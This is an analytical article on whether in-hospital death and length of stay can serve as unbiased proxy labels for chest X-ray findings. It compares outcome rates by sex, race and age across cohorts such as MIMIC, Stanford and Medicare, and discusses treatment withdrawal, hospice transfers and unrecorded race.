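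The third problem they describe is timing, since a surrogate can favor different treatments depending on when researchers measure it. In one trial of two clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, reteplase restored normal blood flow more often than alteplase at 60 minutes (51 against 37 percent) and at 90 minutes (60 against 45 percent). A trial of 15,000 patients then found no survival advantage for reteplase, with 30-day mortality of 7.43 percent against 7.22 percent for alteplase. When the researchers went back to the earlier trial, they saw that alteplase had been ahead at 30 minutes (39 against 27 percent).

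In trials, a scan often serves as a substitute for death, the outcome people want to know about. Using death to label X-rays reverses these roles, because the question is now what the image shows. Death's importance in trials doesn't make it a good measure of whether someone has a broken rib.

Researchers can check a trial's surrogate endpoint by assigning treatments at random, recording both the surrogate and the true endpoint, and seeing whether effects on the surrogate predict effects on the true endpoint. They can't check a proxy label this way because they can't assign patients an age or a race. The closest substitute is a sample of patients for whom they know both the finding and the outcome.

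### A collapsed lung, a fracture and "No Finding"

Fleming and Powers stress that a surrogate is reliable only for a particular use, and the same is true of hospital outcomes. Whether an outcome can stand in for a finding depends on how strongly the two are linked, whether the outcome occurs when the finding could plausibly have caused it, and whether the outcome is independent of the diagnostic label.

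Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that past decisions often change both the thing of interest and its proxy. For instance, enrolling a patient in a treatment program can raise the patient's costs while improving their health. In a hospital, the radiologist's report supplies the diagnostic label and also influences treatment, so a mistake in the report can change the outcome that was supposed to reveal the mistake.

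A collapsed lung (pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung) is too rare for death to be a good substitute for its label. A large one can kill within hours, so it could plausibly lead to death or a longer stay soon after the X-ray. But it is labeled in only 3.4 percent of MIMIC-CXR images, according to Zhang and colleagues. If it were equally common among hospital stays and doubled the risk of death, only about 7 percent of the patients who died would have had one.

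Differences between groups in how often a finding occurs would barely show in death rates. The labels mark a collapsed lung in 4.0 percent of images from White patients and 1.8 percent of those from Black patients. If those rates were correct, and the finding doubled a death risk of about 7 percent, it would change the difference between the groups' death rates by about 0.15 percentage points. Detecting that reliably would take more than 400,000 patients in each group, more than MIMIC-IV contains in total.

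A collapsed lung also illustrates the problem with reports. Suppose that when the report mentions one, doctors insert a drain, 5 percent of patients die and 50 percent stay more than a week. When the report misses it, 25 percent die and only 10 percent stay that long. (These figures are invented.) If reports catch 90 percent of cases in one group and 60 percent in another, then among patients who really have a collapsed lung:

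| | Reports catch 90% | Reports catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Die in hospital | 7% | 13% |
| Stay more than a week | 46% | 34% |

In-hospital death and length of stay are both biased proxies for a finding. Deaths make the group with worse reports seem to have more collapsed lungs than it does, while length of stay makes it seem to have fewer. A test based on length of stay would therefore tend to hide the errors that researchers are looking for.

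**A fracture** on a chest X-ray is usually a broken rib, collarbone or vertebra. A minor one rarely changes what doctors do, so the outcome depends less on the report than it does for a collapsed lung. The other two requirements, a suitable time window and a strong link to the outcome, are harder to meet. A broken rib on the X-ray may have healed years ago, in which case no time window is right. To check a proxy, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, which is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what problems would remain. A perfect predictor of in-hospital death would be nearly useless for finding broken ribs. Fractures appear in the labels of 1.7 percent of MIMIC-CXR images, and even if a fracture doubled the risk of death, about 97 percent of the patients who died would not have had one.

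Any link between fracture and death may come from frailty rather than the fracture, because frail people break bones more easily and also die more often of other illnesses. Fleming and Powers give a parallel from HIV. Pregnant women with low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies, but raising the count late in pregnancy would not protect the baby, because the amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both the low count and the transmission. If frailty drives both fractures and deaths, a group with more frail people will have more deaths among patients with a fracture and among patients without one, so death would not satisfy either of the required equalities.

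"No Finding" does better on frequency, since clear and abnormal X-rays are both common, but "abnormal" covers everything from a small scar to severe pneumonia. Suppose minor abnormalities carry a 2 percent risk of death and serious ones a 20 percent risk, whatever the patient's age. Among patients with abnormal images, if the abnormality is minor in 80 percent of the younger ones and 50 percent of the older ones, 5.6 percent of the younger patients and 11 percent of the older patients die. Death would then be a biased proxy for "abnormal" as a whole, even though it is unbiased for each kind of abnormality. Age groups almost certainly differ in their mix of abnormalities, so the condition probably fails between them for "No Finding", even if hospitals treat everyone alike.

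Timing is also a problem, because a clear chest X-ray on the day of admission doesn't rule out an infection a week later. The radiologist's report can also affect the outcome, since a clear X-ray helps a doctor decide to send a patient home. If the radiologist misses an early pneumonia, the patient may leave the next day, and the record then contains a short stay that agrees with the wrong label.

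## How much do the outcomes' base rates differ by sex, race and age?

In almost every hospital cohort with published figures by age, older patients die in hospital more often than younger ones. Most other differences between groups vary in size, and some reverse, depending on the hospital, the patients included and the cutoff for a long stay. Base rates alone can't show whether an outcome is a biased proxy, but they show how large a difference needs explaining.

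### The Boston X-rays

An appendix by Zhang and colleagues lists how often each group had a good outcome. The table below shows the corresponding percentages for death and long stays. Every percentage is a share of the 42,877 images from hospital stays.

| Group | Share of images | No "No Finding" label | Died in hospital | Stayed over 10 days | Stayed over 7 more days after the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
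| Men | 55.0% | 71.2% | 7.7% | 36.1% | 34.2% |
| Women | 45.0% | 68.5% | 6.4% | 30.5% | 29.6% |
| White | 66.6% | 71.3% | 7.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Black | 15.9% | 64.5% | 4.5% | 26.6% | 27.9% |
| "Other" | 17.6% | 69.8% | 9.6% | 38.9% | 36.6% |
| Aged 18 to 40 | 10.6% | 54.5% | 3.4% | 30.8% | 30.2% |
| Aged 40 to 60 | 31.8% | 63.8% | 5.7% | 31.7% | 31.2% |
| Aged 60 to 80 | 42.4% | 74.2% | 8.1% | 37.3% | 35.1% |
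| Over 80 | 15.2% | 81.5% | 10.3% | 29.0% | 27.5% |
| All | 100% | 69.9% | 7.1% | 33.5% | 32.2% |

Patients over 80 died three times as often as those aged 18 to 40, and patients in the "Other" racial group died twice as often as Black patients. Men died and had long stays more often than women. Long stays became more common with age up to 80 but were least common in patients over 80.

The labeller marked Black patients' images as abnormal less often than White patients', but this explains little of why fewer Black patients died. If every death came from a patient with an abnormal image, about 10 percent of White patients' abnormal images would belong to someone who died. At the same rate, Black patients would have a death rate of about 6.4 percent, but their actual rate is 4.5 percent. The "Other" group's death rate is harder to explain this way, because it was higher than White patients'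 even though the group's images were abnormal slightly less often.

These are shares of images, so a patient with twelve X-rays counts twelve times. Doctors order more X-rays for people who are very ill or stay a long time, which raises the rates of both outcomes. The in-hospital death rate is higher here than among all MIMIC-IV admissions (7.1 against 2.1 percent), partly for this reason and partly because people who need a chest X-ray are sicker to begin with.

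Counting images instead of patients can also make groups with the same death rate look different. For example, two groups might each have 100 patients, of whom 5 die and 95 survive with two X-rays each. If the patients who die have ten X-rays each in one group and four in the other, their images make up 21 percent of the first group's total and 10 percent of the second's. Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of patients behind each percentage, so we can't tell from the table whether this happened in Boston.

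### Stanford admissions

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used the records of 212,140 adults who had stayed at least overnight at Stanford's hospitals. They counted each patient once, picking one admission at random, and defined a long stay as 7 days or more.

| Group | Patients | Died in hospital | Stayed 7 days or more |
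|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 91,455 | 2.8% | 24.6% |
| Women | 120,677 | 1.6% | 16.6% |
| White | 111,452 | 2.0% | 20.5% |
| Black | 8,189 | 2.0% | 24.2% |
| Asian | 30,551 | 2.2% | 17.6% |
| Hispanic | 37,299 | 1.9% | 19.7% |
| "Other" | 24,649 | 2.9% | 20.5% |
| Aged 18 to 30 | 24,638 | 0.7% | 17.4% |
| Aged 30 to 45 | 47,177 | 0.6% | 12.9% |
| Aged 45 to 55 | 28,847 | 1.8% | 20.8% |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 37,717 | 2.5% | 22.9% |
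| Aged 65 to 75 | 38,555 | 2.9% | 23.8% |
| Aged 75 to 90 | 35,206 | 4.1% | 23.9% |

Men again died more often and had more long stays. The relative gap in deaths is wider than in Boston, probably because many of the women came to give birth. Women make up 57 percent of the cohort, and the largest age group, 30 to 45, has the fewest deaths and long stays. Childbirth would lower women's rates even if men and women with the same disease were equally ill.

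Long stays were 7.2 percentage points less common among Black patients than among White patients in Boston, but 3.7 points more common at Stanford. The Stanford gap is more than seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Death rates at Stanford were the same in both groups, but the rate for Black patients is based on about 160 deaths, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.3 percent.

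The two cohorts differ in several ways, and the published tables don't show how much each difference matters. Boston's patients all had chest X-rays, while Stanford's cohort included people with every kind of illness. Stanford's records go back to 1990, and the Boston X-rays are from 2011 to 2016. The hospitals may also differ in how they treat and discharge people. The cutoff for a long stay could matter too, because one group could have more stays of at least 7 days than another (24 percent against 20) but fewer stays of over 10 days (8 percent against 12).

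Over-80s had the fewest long stays of any age group in Boston, but at Stanford patients aged 75 to 90 had as many as those aged 65 to 75 and more than anyone younger. The cutoff may also partly explain this difference, since old people could have many stays of about a week and few very long ones. The age bands differ too, and quick deaths shorten the oldest patients' stays. Waits for a nursing home place, which would lengthen their stays, may vary between hospitals.

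Picking one admission per patient at random avoids the problem of counting images but undercounts deaths, which is a smaller problem. Someone who is admitted five times and dies on the fifth visit has a one-in-five chance of being counted as a death. Black patients returned to Stanford within 30 days more often than White patients (6.0 versus 4.9 percent), so the method may miss a slightly larger share of their deaths.

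### Patients whose race nobody recorded

In both cohorts, the "Other" group had the highest death rate of any racial group. At Stanford, people whose race the hospital never recorded account for most of the excess. Pfohl and colleagues break the group down in a supplement:

| Stanford patients in the "Other" group | Patients | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 502 | 2.6% |
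| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 2,407 | 2.4% |
| Another race, or no matching category | 14,789 | 2.3% |
| Declined to state | 1,587 | 0.9% |
| Unknown | 5,348 | 5.7% |

Without the patients of unknown race, the group's death rate falls from 2.9 to 2.2 percent, close to the 2.0 percent for White patients.

The effect is larger in intensive care. The same team used MIMIC-III, an earlier database of intensive care patients from the same Boston hospital as the X-rays. Of 2,186 patients with unknown race, 20.3 percent died, compared with 12.9 percent of White patients. The patients with unknown race were a tenth of the cohort and accounted for about a sixth of its deaths. Counting them as "Other" raises that group's death rate from 11.7 percent, which is below the rate for White patients, to 16.3 percent, which is above it.

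This makes the X-ray study's results for "Other" patients even harder to interpret. If that group includes patients of unknown race, its higher death rate at the same model score could reflect how hospital staff record race.

The excess most likely arises because staff can't ask someone who arrives unconscious and have little time to complete the record of someone who dies soon after arriving. Death would then be a cause of the missing entry rather than a result of belonging to some group. The low death rate among Stanford patients who declined to answer fits this, because patients must be able to respond to decline. However, that rate is based on only about 15 deaths, and in MIMIC-III the 199 patients who declined died about as often as White patients.

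The pattern does not appear everywhere. Richardson, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Association of race/ethnicity with mortality in patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, followed 10,869 patients at 13 hospitals in the New York area in the spring of 2020. Of the 425 patients with unknown race, 23.5 percent died, compared with 25.1 percent of all patients. But patients with unknown smoking status died at about eight times the rate of people who had never smoked, after adjustment for age, illness and other factors. This difference between race and smoking status may arise because a clerk can sometimes copy a patient's race from an earlier visit, while a smoking history usually requires a conversation.

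Dropping patients of unknown race doesn't solve the problem, because it removes their deaths from the groups they belong to. In MIMIC-III, recorded death rates were 9.2 percent for Black patients and 12.9 percent for White patients. Suppose that everyone of unknown race was either Black or White, with a 20.3 percent death rate in either case. If 12 percent of the unknown-race patients were Black, the same share as among patients recorded as Black or White, the corrected rates would be 10.5 and 13.7 percent. If half were Black, the rates would be 13.1 and 13.4 percent, and the gap would nearly vanish. Half is unlikely, but researchers can't rule it out from the records alone.

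### Crude and age-adjusted rates

All the rates so far are crude, which means the number of deaths divided by the number of patients (or images). A crude rate combines how dangerous a hospital stay is at each age with how many patients there are of each age. For group $g$,

$$\text{crude rate}_g = \sum_a w_{g,a}\, r_{g,a}$$

where $w_{g,a}$ is the share of the group in age band $a$ and $r_{g,a}$ is the death rate in that band. An age-adjusted rate replaces each group's own shares with a common set $w_a$, such as the age mix of all patients together:

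$$\text{age-adjusted rate}_g = \sum_a w_a\, r_{g,a}$$

In the New York COVID-19 cohort, White patients had the highest crude death rate, 29.5 percent, compared with 26.5 percent for Asian, 22.1 percent for Black and 21.8 percent for Hispanic patients. They were also the oldest, with a median age of 72, against 65 for Black and 59 for Hispanic patients. Fifty-seven percent of White patients were 70 or older, compared with 37 percent of Black patients.

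Suppose that 15 percent of patients under 70 died and 35 percent of those 70 or older, whatever their race. These two rates are invented, but the age shares used here are real. The crude death rate would be 26.4 percent for White patients and 22.5 percent for Black patients, because a larger share of the White patients were 70 or older. Adjusted to the age mix of the whole cohort, in which 41 percent were 70 or older, both rates would be 23.2 percent.

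Richardson and colleagues used a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, insurance, smoking status and other illnesses. Its hazard ratios compare how fast two groups die while in the hospital, with 1 meaning no difference. The ratio for Black compared with White patients was 0.92 (95 percent confidence interval 0.82 to 1.02), so most of the large crude gap disappeared after adjustment. Hispanic patients died at a lower rate than White patients in the first few days and at a higher rate after about day 19, so a single percentage can't describe the difference.

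Conversely, crude death rates can be nearly equal in groups that differ in age. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Hospitalization Outcomes Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 14 million hospital stays paid for by traditional Medicare, the US public insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities or kidney failure. In the 14 months before the pandemic, 2.80 percent of stays by White patients ended in death, compared with 2.75 percent for Black patients and 2.77 percent for Hispanic patients. But the White patients were 73 years old on average, the Black patients 66 and the Hispanic patients 64.

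Death rates adjusted only for age would probably be higher for Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients. That wouldn't show whether hospitals treat them worse, because younger people on Medicare often have a disability or end-stage kidney disease. The kidney disease affected 17 percent of the Black patients and 4 percent of the White patients. Also adjusting for kidney disease and disability changes the question to whether equally ill patients of the same age die equally often. Song and colleagues warn against adjusting too much, arguing that earlier COVID-19 studies probably underestimated racial disparities because they adjusted for social factors associated with race.

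Age can't plausibly account for the whole difference in death rates between Black and White patients in the Boston X-rays. If Black patients died at the same rate as everyone else their age, a death rate of 4.5 percent would require about half of their images to come from people under 40 and the rest from people between 40 and 60. In the cohort as a whole, 58 percent of images come from people over 60. Other possible causes include the reasons for admission, the number of X-rays per patient and decisions about care at the end of life.

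For a proxy label, the crude difference already matters, because the condition for an unbiased proxy makes no allowance for age. If White patients are older, and pneumonia is deadlier in old age, White patients with pneumonia will die more often than Black patients with pneumonia, even if hospitals treat everyone of a given age identically. Researchers can get around this by comparing only patients of similar age. The condition then becomes

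$$O \perp G \mid Y, A$$

where $A$ is age, and it is easier to defend. The price is smaller groups, which is a serious cost when the outcome is as rare as death.

### The same hospital with different patients

The death rate in intensive care depends heavily on how researchers select the stays, even within data from the one Boston hospital behind MIMIC. *MIMIC-IF* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2021) used each patient's first intensive care stay in MIMIC-IV, excluded stays under 12 hours or over 10 days, and found that about 7 percent of patients died. The 10-day limit removes many of the sickest patients. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) selected stays from MIMIC-IV differently, and 12.0 percent of its 17,883 training stays and 11.2 percent of its 4,400 test stays ended in death. The MIMIC-III cohort included only stays of at least 48 hours, which removes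 patients who recover quickly, and about 13 percent of its patients died.

Meng and colleagues also dropped patients of unknown race from their comparison of groups. Al Noman and colleagues use five racial categories, none of them "unknown", so any such patients in their data are probably in "Other". The death rate in the "Other" group was 17.4 percent (116 of 666 stays), compared with 10.1 percent for White patients (304 of 2,997) and 8.7 percent for Black patients (41 of 472).

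The gap between Black and White patients in that test set is small enough to be due to chance, and its direction depends on insurance. Among stays paid for by Medicare, a rough stand-in for older age, 14.9 percent of Black patients and 12.7 percent of White patients died. Among all other stays, the rates were 4.3 and 7.7 percent. Black patients had only 29 deaths in the Medicare group and 12 in the other, so neither difference is firm, but together they show how comparing overall rates by race can miss opposite differences within subgroups.

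The next table compares crude death rates by sex and race across the cohorts. Pfohl and colleagues also took a cohort from eICU, a database of intensive care stays at hospitals across the United States. Patients in this cohort spent at least 48 hours in intensive care.

| Cohort | Women | Men | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston X-rays (images) | 6.4% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Stanford, all admissions | 1.6% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
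| Medicare, before the pandemic | not given | not given | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| MIMIC-III intensive care | 13.5% | 13.0% | 12.9% | 9.2% |
| eICU intensive care | 11.6% | 11.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| MIMIC-IV intensive care, test set | not given | not given | 10.1% | 8.7% |
| New York, COVID-19 | not given | not given | 29.5% | 22.1% |

The difference in death rates between men and women disappears in intensive care. It is also absent among White patients in the MIMIC-IV test set, of whom 10.2 percent of women and 10.1 percent of men died. This may be because sex affects who becomes ill enough for intensive care more than it affects what happens there. A researcher who finds a sex gap in deaths across a whole hospital therefore shouldn't expect to find it in that hospital's intensive care data.

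Crude death rates for Black patients are equal to or lower than those for White patients in all seven cohorts. This is limited evidence of a general pattern, because three of the cohorts come from one hospital and crude rates ignore differences in age. The pattern also didn't hold during the pandemic, when in-hospital deaths among Medicare patients without COVID-19 rose from 2.75 to 3.55 percent for Black patients and from 2.80 to 3.30 percent for White patients. After adjustment, the increase was 0.48 percentage points larger for Black patients. Including COVID-19 patients, the crude rates were 5.3 percent for Black patients and 4.6 percent for White patients. A dataset that spans 2020, as the current MIMIC-IV does, combines periods with different gaps between Black and White patients.

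Death rates rose with age in all four cohorts that report them by age band, apart from a small dip in Stanford patients in their thirties and early forties. The oldest group died about six times as often as the youngest at Stanford, three times as often in the Boston X-ray cohort and in MIMIC-III, and twice as often in eICU.

There is less evidence on length of stay, because only Boston and Stanford report it by group. Men had more long stays than women in both. The order of Black and White patients reversed between the two, as did the position of the oldest patients. Anyone who uses a long stay as a proxy label would need to calculate the rates in their own data at more than one cutoff, counting each patient once and keeping unknown race as a separate category.

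## What besides disease decides who is recorded as dying in hospital?

Two equally ill patients can have different entries for in-hospital death because of decisions about their care. A family may ask doctors to stop treatment or to continue it. A patient may be moved to a hospice and die there two days later, which the hospital doesn't count as an in-hospital death. An emergency department may send a patient home, leaving the hospital with no outcome to record. These decisions differ between groups of patients, and they don't all shift recorded death rates in the same direction.

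### Decisions to stop treatment

Withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment means that doctors stop a ventilator, dialysis or drugs that maintain blood pressure, usually because they expect a poor recovery or because the patient would not have wanted to go on. Death normally follows soon. Withdrawal adds a death to the hospital's record if the patient would otherwise have left alive, but changes only the date of death if the patient would have died there anyway.

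Hennessey, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment and Hospice Referral*, studied 4,121 people in a US trauma registry who arrived at hospital in 2022 with a severe brain injury. The registry counts both stopping life-sustaining treatment and deciding not to start it as withdrawal.

| Group | Patients | Median age | Treatment withdrawn | Died in hospital | Went to a hospice |
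|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,364 | 51 | 32.0% | 43.1% | 5.3% |
| Black | 712 | 33 | 14.3% | 36.7% | 1.4% |
| Hispanic | 588 | 34 | 16.3% | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Other races | 457 | 44 | 24.5% | 45.0% | 2.2% |

The team writes that White patients had the highest death rate, but its own table puts patients of other races slightly higher.

White patients were much older, and the odds of withdrawal rose by about 4 percent with each year of age. But after adjustment for age and several measures of injury severity, the odds of withdrawal for Black patients were still about half those for White patients (odds ratio 0.49, 95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.65). Black patients didn't clearly have milder injuries. Nearly half of them arrived with pupils that didn't react to light, a sign of severe damage, compared with 39 percent of White patients. The registry doesn't contain the reasons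 for each decision, but Hennessey and colleagues suggest culture, religion, income and families' medical knowledge as possible influences.

A simple formula shows how far withdrawal could move these death rates. Let $d$ be a group's recorded death rate, $w$ the share of patients whose treatment doctors withdrew, and $r$ the share of those patients who would otherwise have left the hospital alive. If everyone in the withdrawal group died in hospital, the death rate with continued treatment for all would have been

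$$u = d - w\,r$$

For White patients this is $0.431 - 0.320\,r$, and for Black patients $0.367 - 0.143\,r$. With the same $r$ in both groups, the gap shrinks from 6.4 to 4.6 percentage points if $r$ is 10 percent and disappears if $r$ is about 36 percent. Above that, Black patients would have had the higher death rate. Nobody knows $r$, and it could differ between groups if, for example, doctors and families stopped treatment for Black patients only in the most hopeless cases.

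Up to 74 percent of the deaths among White patients followed a withdrawal of treatment, compared with at most 39 percent among Black patients. A model trained to predict death in this cohort would therefore learn partly about injuries and partly about decisions to withdraw treatment, in proportions that depend on race.

*Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of 81 studies of severe brain injury, reports that older age repeatedly predicted withdrawal more strongly than the severity of the injury did. Age does affect recovery, but the reviewers thought it carried more weight in these decisions than clinical evidence could justify. Some of the steep rise in hospital deaths with age may therefore come from how doctors and families respond to a patient's age.

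### Code status at the hospital behind MIMIC

Hennessey and colleagues' patients came from hospitals across the United States. The evidence from the Boston hospital that supplied the X-rays is less clear. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2018), in *Racial Disparities and Mistrust in End-of-Life Care*, found racial disparities in end-of-life care in that hospital's MIMIC-III records. *Modeling Mistrust in End-of-Life Care* (2018) reports that Black patients spent longer on ventilators than White patients near the end of life (p = 0.005), while the difference for drugs that raise blood pressure could be chance (p = 0.12). It also scored patients' mistrust of staff from signs such as agitation, and treatment differed more between patients with high and low scores than between races. Longer treatment gives a patient more time to recover, but it may only postpone a death in hospital, which leaves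 the in-hospital death label unchanged.

Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care*, compared the code status of patients at the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, between July 2019 and December 2020. Code status is the standing order that tells staff how far to go to keep a patient alive. Among the 1,259 patients who died, 74.1 percent of White patients and 65.7 percent of Black patients had the most limited order, "comfort measures only". When they died, 23.5 percent of Black patients and 14.8 percent of White patients were on dialysis.

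These percentages cover only patients who died, so they can't show whether the orders raised anyone's death rate. The team reports that the difference in comfort orders was no longer significant after adjustment for age and severity of illness. But the adjusted figures seem to describe a different set of people. Patients of unknown race who died had comfort orders less often than White patients who died, yet their adjusted odds of having one were 1.59 times as high. That makes sense only if the adjustment covered all 9,083 intensive care stays, including those of survivors.

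Across all intensive care stays, 9.2 percent of White patients' stays and 8.4 percent of Black patients' stays ended in death under a comfort order. Total death rates were 12.4 and 12.8 percent, respectively. The 0.8-point difference in deaths under comfort orders is too small to account for much of the 2.6-point gap between White and Black patients in the Boston X-rays, though those X-rays are several years older and include patients from ordinary wards.

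### Fewer limits on treatment, but more deaths

After a cardiac arrest in hospital, groups with fewer limits on treatment have more deaths, the opposite of what we would expect if those limits were the main reason for group differences. *Race and Ethnicity and Early Do Not Attempt Resuscitation Orders* (Raymond-King, Wan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 93,843 patients at more than 350 US hospitals whom staff revived after their hearts stopped during a hospital stay. Doctors can then enter an order not to try again if the heart stops a second time. Such an order doesn't by itself end other treatment, but it can lead staff to give less of it.

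Within 72 hours, 37.4 percent of White patients had such an order, compared with 32.7 percent of Black, 33.2 percent of Hispanic, and 33.4 percent of American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Yet 39.0 percent of White patients left the hospital alive, compared with about 34 percent in each of the other three groups.

Having fewer orders is very unlikely to have caused the extra deaths among Black patients. If the orders raise the death rate at all, the survival gap would have been wider had both groups had them equally often. Other differences between the groups probably outweigh the effect of the orders. Half of the Black patients had failing kidneys, compared with a third of the White patients, and their hearts were less likely to have stopped in a rhythm that an electric shock can correct (11 versus 19 percent). Raymond-King and colleagues also cite earlier research that links the gap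 to nurse staffing and hospital resources. So limits on treatment tend to raise White patients' recorded death rate relative to other groups', but differences in illness or care can have a larger effect in the opposite direction.

### Recoveries that nobody can observe

Once doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies, nobody can find out whether that patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) examines how this affects a model meant to predict recovery after cardiac arrest, defined as waking up enough to follow spoken commands and leaving the hospital alive. The study used records of 2,676 patients whom doctors had revived at one US hospital. The outcome was known for 1,026 of them, but unknowable for the other 1,650 (62 percent) because doctors had withdrawn treatment.

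They trained ten models that differed only in how they handled those 1,650 patients. Four used only the hospital's data, for instance by leaving the patients out or assuming that none would have recovered. The other six used estimates from a panel of 38 specialists, who had read the case histories and judged each patient's chance of recovery with continued treatment.

On patients with known outcomes, the ten models were almost equally good, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. On the others they disagreed widely. Doctors often treat a 1 percent chance of recovery as the point below which continued treatment makes no sense, so the team counted how many of the withdrawn patients each model would leave below that line:

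| How the model treated patients after withdrawal | Share given a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|
| Left them out | 30.1% |
| Assumed that none would have recovered | 52.0% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar patient with continued treatment | 23.4% |
| Used every expert's estimate | 6.7% |
| Used the most hopeful expert's estimate | 0.6% |

For 323 patients, about one in five, at least one model predicted a chance of 1 percent or less while another predicted more than 10 percent. Predictions for one patient ranged from under 5 percent to over 70 percent. The usual test can't show which model is right, because it can only use patients whose outcomes are known.

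Anyone who trains a model on in-hospital death makes the choice in the second row of this table by default. A patient who died after treatment was withdrawn gets the same label as one who died despite every effort. The label correctly records the death, but using it to measure how ill the patient was assumes that every decision to stop treatment was right.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) reports experts' estimates of whether patients who died after life support was limited or withdrawn would have recovered if it had continued. The median estimate was under 1 percent. Still, in 64 percent of 1,431 cases at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1 percent or more, and in 14 percent at least one put it at 10 percent or more. In nearly half the cases, the experts disagreed about whether the chance was below 1 percent.

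These estimates make an $r$ of 36 percent look implausible after a cardiac arrest, but they don't show whether the brain injury figures are right. Doctors find it extremely hard to predict recovery from a severe brain injury. The experts also estimated the chance that a patient would wake and leave, while $r$ includes everyone who would have left alive, even unconscious. They knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. The team didn't collect data on race because the hospital's records of it were unreliable, so the estimates can't show whether withdrawal prevents more recoveries in one racial group than in another.

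Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used the expert estimates to evaluate models. For 1,429 of their 2,497 patients, recovery could not be observed because of withdrawal or because organ failure or a second arrest had cut treatment short. A model trained only on known outcomes had an AUROC of 0.882 on patients with known outcomes. On the others, its predictions differed from the experts' average by a mean of 41 percentage points. By the experts' standard, it greatly overestimated the chance of recovery, which isn't surprising, since 68 percent of the patients it was trained on had recovered.

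A second model, trained to stay close to the experts' estimates, had almost the same AUROC, 0.884, and differed from the experts by only 5 points on uncertain patients. But it was much too pessimistic about patients with known outcomes. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, rose from 0.116 to 0.407, while giving every patient a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25. AUROC didn't reflect these changes because it depends only on how a model ranks patients, not on whether its probabilities are accurate. The experts' estimates are also opinions, so closeness to them doesn't prove that a model is right about any patient.

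### Where the death is counted

A hospice gives dying people comfort instead of trying to cure them, either in its own building or at the patient's home. When a hospital sends a dying patient to a hospice, it records the patient as discharged alive. Thirty-day death avoids this problem because it counts everyone who dies within 30 days of admission, wherever they die.

*In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality* (Law, Bosch and colleagues, 2024) measured deaths in hospital and deaths within 30 days among 2.55 million Medicare patients who went into intensive care with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Safety-net hospitals treat an unusually large share of poor and underinsured patients.

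| Share of patients with sepsis | Safety-net hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Died during the hospital stay | 28.2% | 26.4% |
| Died within 30 days of admission | 39.0% | 38.7% |
| – in the hospital | 26.8% | 25.6% |
| – in a hospice | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| – elsewhere | 6.5% | 6.5% |

After adjustment for patients' age, illnesses and circumstances, and for hospital features, the odds of in-hospital death were 9 percent higher at safety-net hospitals than at other hospitals, but the odds of 30-day death were about the same (odds ratio 1.01, 95 percent confidence interval 0.99 to 1.04). Safety-net hospitals sent fewer patients to hospices, so more of their patients died in hospital.

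This seemingly small difference had large effects on rankings. Of the 666 safety-net hospitals, 174 did significantly worse than average when judged by in-hospital death. When judged by 30-day death, 88 of those were no longer significantly worse than average, but about 50 others were.

A bias between hospitals can become a bias between racial groups, because Black patients made up 17 percent of sepsis patients at safety-net hospitals and 8 percent at other hospitals. Black patients also use hospice less in general. In *Black and White older adults' end-of-life experiences*, relatives and other proxies reported at least three days of hospice care for 42 percent of the White people who had died and 25 percent of the Black people. This difference in hospice use lowers White patients' in-hospital death rate relative to Black patients'.

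*Patient and Hospital Factors Associated With Differences in Mortality Rates* (Asch, Islam and colleagues, 2021) shows the size of this effect among 44,217 Medicare patients admitted with COVID-19 in 2020. Within 30 days, 10.2 percent of Black patients and 7.9 percent of White patients died in hospital. A further 3.3 percent of Black patients and 5.0 percent of White patients went to a hospice. Counting these transfers with the deaths gives 13.5 and 12.9 percent, which removes about three quarters of the crude gap. However, the Black patients were younger, and adjusting for age and sex widened the combined gap to 14.8 versus 12.8 percent. The difference was no longer significant when Asch and colleagues also compared patients within the same hospital.

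In the brain injury registry, the same correction widens the gap between White and Black patients from 6.4 to 10.3 percentage points. Deaths and hospice transfers together account for 48.4 percent of White patients and 38.1 percent of Black patients. White patients more often died in hospital and also more often went to a hospice.

A family's choice of comfort over further treatment can raise or lower a group's in-hospital death rate, depending on how fast the patient dies. Half of the withdrawals of treatment after severe brain injury happened by the second day in hospital, and many of those patients probably died before a transfer could be arranged. Slower illnesses leave more time to arrange one. At Beth Israel Deaconess, 1,259 intensive care stays ended in death and 398 in a transfer to hospice, so about a quarter of these very ill patients count as survivors under the in-hospital death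 label.

### Who gets admitted

An in-hospital death label exists only for people whom doctors decide to admit, which is a case of selective observation. A stricter standard for admission raises a group's recorded death rate even when the group is no sicker. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups come to an emergency department, and that 8 in each group are so ill that they will die in hospital. If doctors admit 500 people from one group, including those 8, its in-hospital death rate is 1.6 percent. If they admit only 400 from the other group, including its 8, its rate is 2.0 percent.

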